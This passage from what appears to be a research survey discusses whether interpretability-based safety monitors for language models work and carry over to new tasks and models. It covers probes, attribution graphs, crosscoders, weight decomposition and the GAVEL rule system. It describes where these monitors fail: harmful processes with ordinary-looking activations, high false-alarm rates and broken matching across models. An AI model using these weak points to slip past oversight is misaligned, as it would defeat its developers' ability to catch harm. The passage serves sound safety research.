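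This arrangement investigates only what the screen flags. If a harmful process produces ordinary-looking activations, the probe misses it and nobody computes the graph that might have revealed it. Random sampling helps only a little. In the same example, reviewing 5% of the requests that passed would add about 47,000 checks a day, nearly as many as the alarms, and would have a 23% chance of including at least one of the five harmful requests the probe missed.

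An investigation can also come too late, because an agent may send data or run a harmful command within seconds, and explaining why it did so does not undo the damage. The investigation may also fail to find an explanation. Anthropic's researchers were satisfied with attribution graphs on only about a quarter of prompts, and those prompts were much shorter than the record of an agent that has worked for hours.

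We think there is a strong case for using attribution graphs and ablations in investigations, and a much weaker one for using attention measures and product terms. Attribution graphs and ablations are too slow to run on all traffic, and they are most useful when a person can design a follow-up experiment. Some attention measures and product terms take little enough computation to run on every request, so a developer could add them to the first screen if they outperform a well-trained nonlinear probe at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the service.

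## Whether a monitor carries over to new tasks and new models

An attention measure that improves a monitor may stop working when users bring new kinds of requests or the developer releases a new model. On a new task, the model is unchanged, but the warning signs may look different. After an update or fine-tuning, each attention head has the same layer and index, but its role and usual range of scores may shift. With a model from another family, the monitor's inputs no longer correspond to the same components, because the new model has different numbers of layers and heads and learned its weights separately.

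### Transfer results side by side

The table shows how monitors performed when researchers moved them to a new setting. The last row covers a system of shared rules that *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tested on four models. Scores are AUROC unless marked otherwise, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Monitor | What changed | Refitted? | Trained for the new setting | Carried over |
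|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | Kind of reasoning problem | No | 0.70 to 0.92 | 0.44 to 0.70 |
| CodeCircuit | Programming language | No | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| CHARM | Answers about documents to summaries, and the reverse | No | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| Polynomial probe on Gemma | Source of the prompts | No | – | Caught 82% of toxic prompts, flagged 8.0% of harmless ones |
| Frozen guardrail probes | Harmless model update | No | – | AUROC changed little, false-alarm rate shifted |
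| Lookback Lens | Llama 2 7B to 13B | Only a regression between the two sets of heads | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LEMON | Language models not used in training | No | – | Up to 0.14 above the strongest baseline |
| Outlier detector for quirky models | Mistral to Llama | Yes | 0.995 on Mistral, 0.865 on Llama | – |
| GAVEL | Mistral to three other model families | Detector yes, rules no | 0.99 on Mistral | – |

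On new tasks, the scores of CRV and CHARM fell by between 0.09 and 0.37. An activation probe in the same test as CHARM fell by about as much, so these results don't show that interactions transfer worse than activations.

The only result for an updated model comes from an activation monitor, but any monitor's false alarms could shift in the same way. Among the cases with a new model, only LEMON used its trained detector unchanged. The last two rows show whether a recipe works on another model, which is a weaker claim than saying that a trained monitor works on another model.

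### The matching problem

The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 12 in layer 9 of one model need not correspond to the head with the same number in another. A layer with 12 heads has 479 million possible orders.

Learned features are harder to match across models, because researchers train a new set for each model and choose how many features it has. One set may have a single feature for threats where another has five narrower ones. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the features of two models have no predefined correspondence. A monitor that relies on the link from feature 4,071 to feature 88,210 therefore can't be applied directly to a new model, because those numbers don't identify the same features there.

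Links are harder to match than single components, because both ends have to be right. If researchers identify each component's counterpart correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they get both ends of a link right 64% of the time and all four components of a four-component path right 41% of the time.

### Matching by function, by graph shape or by joint training

One solution is to match components by what they do. Chu and colleagues used one scoring rule, without head numbers, to find harm-detection heads in six models. The method needs a separate test for each function, so it only works for functions that researchers already know about.

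Attention heads with the same function can also have opposite effects in different models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found an example in Pythia, a family of open models. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. When the task is to choose between "Mary" and "John", these heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance by suppressing the right name, but help Pythia by suppressing the wrong one. A monitor that treated their activity as a sign of trouble would therefore work on GPT-2 small but be wrong about Pythia.

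Graph measures, such as the share of attention on the prompt or the number of links per node, do not rely on names and have the same definition in every model. Their typical values differ between models because they depend on the number of layers, the set of features and the pruning rule. A developer could correct for this by measuring each model's graphs on harmless prompts. Suppose harmless graphs have 400 links on average in the old model, with a standard deviation of 50, and 900 in the new one, with a standard deviation of 150. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would then go off at 550 links in the old model and 1,350 in the new one. The correction needs no examples of harm, but it assumes that harm moves the measure by the same number of standard deviations in both models.

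A third approach is to learn one set of features for two models at once, with a network called a crosscoder. Both models process the same text, which gives activations $x_1$ and $x_2$. In simplified form, the crosscoder computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(E_1x_1 + E_2x_2), \qquad \hat{x}_1 = D_1a, \qquad \hat{x}_2 = D_2a$$

where $a$ is the shared list of features, and training makes both reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active. Feature 17 is then the same entry for both models by construction. But the crosscoder has to be trained again when a third model arrives, and a shared feature can still feed different components in each model. Anthropic's two "green" features showed how much that can matter even within one model.

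### Components found in the weights

Heads are units that the architecture imposes, and transcoder features belong to a substitute for the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for components in the model's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

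Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. If $V_c = (1, 1)$ and $U_c = (2, 0)$, an input of (0.5, 0.3) gives a reading of 0.8, and the subcomponent writes $0.8\,U_c = (1.6, 0)$.

A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind. VPD looks for one in which the model needs few pieces for any given token:

1. A second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every token.
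2. VPD multiplies each piece by some number between $g$ and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while VPD can shrink or remove a piece with an importance of 0.
3. Training penalises any change in the model's output, high importance values, and pieces that matter for many tokens.
4. VPD draws some of the multipliers at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.

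Step 4 guards against discarding two pieces that cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. A method that only removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would discard both. VPD also tests partial removals, so it counts both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. When the model ran with only the pieces whose importance was above zero, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original had reached after 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also fails under a long search for damaging removals. The divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would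 not be desirable, but the sharp rise means that the importance values are reliable only for mild tests.

The method gives a direct measure of links inside attention. Leaving out the adjustment for the distance between tokens, a head's attention score from the current token $t$ to an earlier token $s$ is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_c\cdot x_t)\,(U_c\cdot U_{c'})\,(V_{c'}\cdot x_s)$$

where $c$ runs over the query pieces and $c'$ over the key pieces. The middle factor is a fixed property of the weights, and the outer two show how active each piece is on this prompt. With readings of 2 and 1.5 and a middle factor of 0.4, the pair adds 1.2 to the score.

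One such pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Bushnaq and colleagues removed query pieces one at a time, and only removing this pair's query piece caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. A monitor that followed a single head would have recorded only part of this behaviour.

The main advantage for transfer is that the number of pieces depends less on the researcher's choices than the number of transcoder features does. When the team allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. However, a new model needs a new decomposition, and someone still has to match its pieces with the old ones. A 67-million-parameter model is also far smaller than any a developer would need to monitor.

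A faster method looks for links between whole heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared the directions in which an earlier head can write with those from which a later head reads. If $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions, the score is

$$\text{PK} = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

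In GPT-2 small, the score is 64 when the two sets are identical, 0 when they share nothing, and about 5.3 on average for two random sets. An S-inhibition head scores high with a name mover and two backup name movers, which matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching. The score can be calculated without prompts. The team also applied the method to two models from other families, each with about half a billion parameters.

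Different measures of the links between heads often rank the strongest links differently. Across all pairs of heads, the new score and an older one had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. A high score shows only that two heads could communicate, so it is more useful for choosing which links to monitor than for detecting whether the model uses them on a particular prompt.

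### How far circuits recur

Matching a circuit's components across models may be worth the effort if models tend to solve a task with the same circuit, and early evidence suggested that they might. Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost that role at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head stopped identifying the next item in sequences such as numbers and days, just as a head six layers later began doing so.

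The algorithm for the names task stayed the same throughout. The team used path patching to measure how much of the effect at each of three steps came from the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It did not change suddenly when individual heads swapped roles. The larger models used much the same steps, although the smallest of them had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. This suggests that after a model is updated, a monitor should identify the heads it tracks again by function, even though their numbering has not changed.

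These models all come from one family and learned from the same data. Tigges and colleagues chose simple tasks that small models can do, and they did not study fine-tuning. They expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

Li and Subramani (2026) raise a different doubt in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a newer study of six tasks in five larger models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of components by estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its 1,000 prompts.

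| Components | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specific to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | Hardly |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | Yes |

When circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the recurring components are MLP layers that the model needs for nearly everything, so a monitor for such a circuit would respond to almost any request. Monitoring a task's recurring neurons instead would miss most of what happens on a given prompt.

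The results also depend on the method used to score components. A second method gave 78.4% reuse and a gap of 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Switching methods could therefore look like a larger change in the model than switching tasks does.

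Li and Subramani did not match components between models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares model families and reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama were 52% to 82% similar in structure. The paper warns against calling such patterns universal. Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks can also have much in common, which is another reason for caution.

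### Two algorithms for the same sums

Models can give the same answers by different methods. The standard example comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, who trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Both of the algorithms they describe place each number on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

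where $p$ is the size of the clock and $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. For 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the angles are 240° and 180°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn. That is the position of 2. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points and finds which slice of the circle contains it. The logits for a possible answer $c$ are

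$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor makes Pizza weak when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is the centre, the factor is 0, and every answer gets the same logit. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. On the 59-number clock used by Zhong and colleagues, a Pizza network reduced to one circle got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The full Pizza and Clock networks both got every sum right.

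Attention supplies the multiplication that Clock needs, while Pizza can do without it. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could adjust its attention, and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as they could adjust it more. Wider networks switched only when they could adjust it more than narrower ones. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and many used arrangements that were not circular.

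The two formulas give the same answers but differ greatly in their joint effects. For 4 + 4 = 8 on a 12-hour clock, both give the right answer a logit of 1. The table shows the logits they give when one or both input vectors are set to zero.

| Inputs present | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 0 |

Clock multiplies its inputs, so its output is 0 unless both are present, and the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Pizza averages its inputs, so the joint effect is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. A monitor built on a Clock network might treat a joint effect near 0 as a sign of a fault, and it would then flag a correct calculation in a Pizza network. It could equally miss a real fault, because a faulty process in one model can resemble the normal process in another.

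A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that these two algorithms are versions of one method, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly equivalent numbers, and the correct answer is the one that appears in every set. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues for a common structure, based on the shape of the internal representations.

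Both sides could be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement in several ways, each with different machine code. An interaction monitor works at the level that corresponds to machine code. Similarity between models at the abstract level would help researchers look for the right components in a new model, but it would not make link strengths from the old model valid there.

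Large language models may differ less in how they do simple addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all add numbers below 100 with a form of the Clock algorithm. The detailed analysis of heads and neurons covers only GPT-J, so the individual links between components might still differ across the three models.

### Shared rules in GAVEL

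GAVEL avoids matching components by sharing descriptions of behaviour instead. Rozenfeld and colleagues define 23 cognitive elements, which are named pieces of behaviour or topics, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes. Nine rules combine the elements into kinds of misuse. The elements and rules consist only of text, so developers can share them, but each model needs its own detector:

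1. For each element, the developer starts with about 300 short example texts.
2. The model receives each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising it. GAVEL records the output of a range of attention layers as the model writes.
3. A small recurrent network learns to estimate from these activations how likely it is that each element is present.
4. During a real conversation, GAVEL keeps a list of the elements that have appeared so far and raises an alarm when they satisfy a rule.

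The rule for a scammer posing as a tax authority requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. If $x_{\text{threat}}$ and $x_{\text{tax}}$ are 1 when an element has appeared and 0 otherwise, the rule is

$$\text{alarm} = x_{\text{threat}}\cdot x_{\text{tax}}$$

An ordinary question about taxes does not trigger GAVEL. The product resembles a term in a polynomial probe, except that a person wrote it. GAVEL detects combinations of elements but does not measure how the model's components affect one another.

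On Mistral 7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 over the nine kinds of misuse, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained on activations for each whole kind of misuse. The two differed more on harmless conversations about related subjects, of which GAVEL flagged almost none and the classifier flagged 7%. GAVEL's detectors, trained on English examples, also caught 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time per token.

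These results may overstate how well GAVEL works, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations in one public dataset and 0.8% in another. If 100 of a million daily conversations were harmful and GAVEL detected about 92% of them, as its average scores imply, roughly one alarm in 960 would be real at the higher false-alarm rate and one in 88 at the lower rate.

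Rozenfeld and colleagues tested whether the rules carry over by using the same rules and example texts with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. They report that the safeguards worked on all three, although smaller or weaker models sometimes had noisier activations. They believe the rules compensated for this noise because an alarm depends on several elements.

This is good evidence that the recipe works on several models of similar size. It is weaker evidence for an advantage over probes, because the labelled prompts used to train an ordinary probe are also text, so a developer can run them through a new model and retrain the probe. The comparison with other safeguards used Mistral. GAVEL does let a developer change a policy by editing a rule, without collecting new examples or retraining the detector, as long as the elements already exist.

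### A test that would settle a claim of transfer

A convincing test would keep some tasks and some model families out of development. For example, a team could build its monitor with three tasks and three families, then test it on a fourth task and three new families. The team should report separate results for the new task on familiar models, familiar tasks on new models, and the new task on new models. It could also test fine-tuned versions of the familiar models to see whether the monitor still works after a model is updated. A single average over all these cases could hide a complete failure in one of them.

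The team should fix the threshold before it sees any test results. If the monitor has to be rescaled for each model, the team should also fix the rescaling procedure in advance, and the procedure should use only harmless examples, which every developer has. Choosing the best threshold afterwards would not test how well the monitor works without labelled failures from the new task or model, and a developer with enough of those to choose a threshold could also train a new monitor.

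The most important baseline is an activation probe retrained on the new model. The team could train it with 50, 500 and 5,000 labelled examples to see how many it needs to outperform the transferred monitor. If 50 are enough, transfer saves very little work. The comparison should also include a text classifier, since it runs on a new model's conversations without matching or retraining.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far more data than most of these studies used. In the introduction's example, the rate had to fall to 0.01% before about half the alarms were real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a team needs about 30,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. Those cases should come from ordinary use, because GAVEL's false-alarm rate was much higher on one set of ordinary conversations than on the harmless conversations written for its test.

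Testing a monitor on more prompts cannot make up for testing it on too few models. If a monitor succeeds on all three new model families tested, and these are a random sample, the 95% lower bound on the share of families where it would succeed is only 37%. Ten successes out of ten would raise that bound to 74%.
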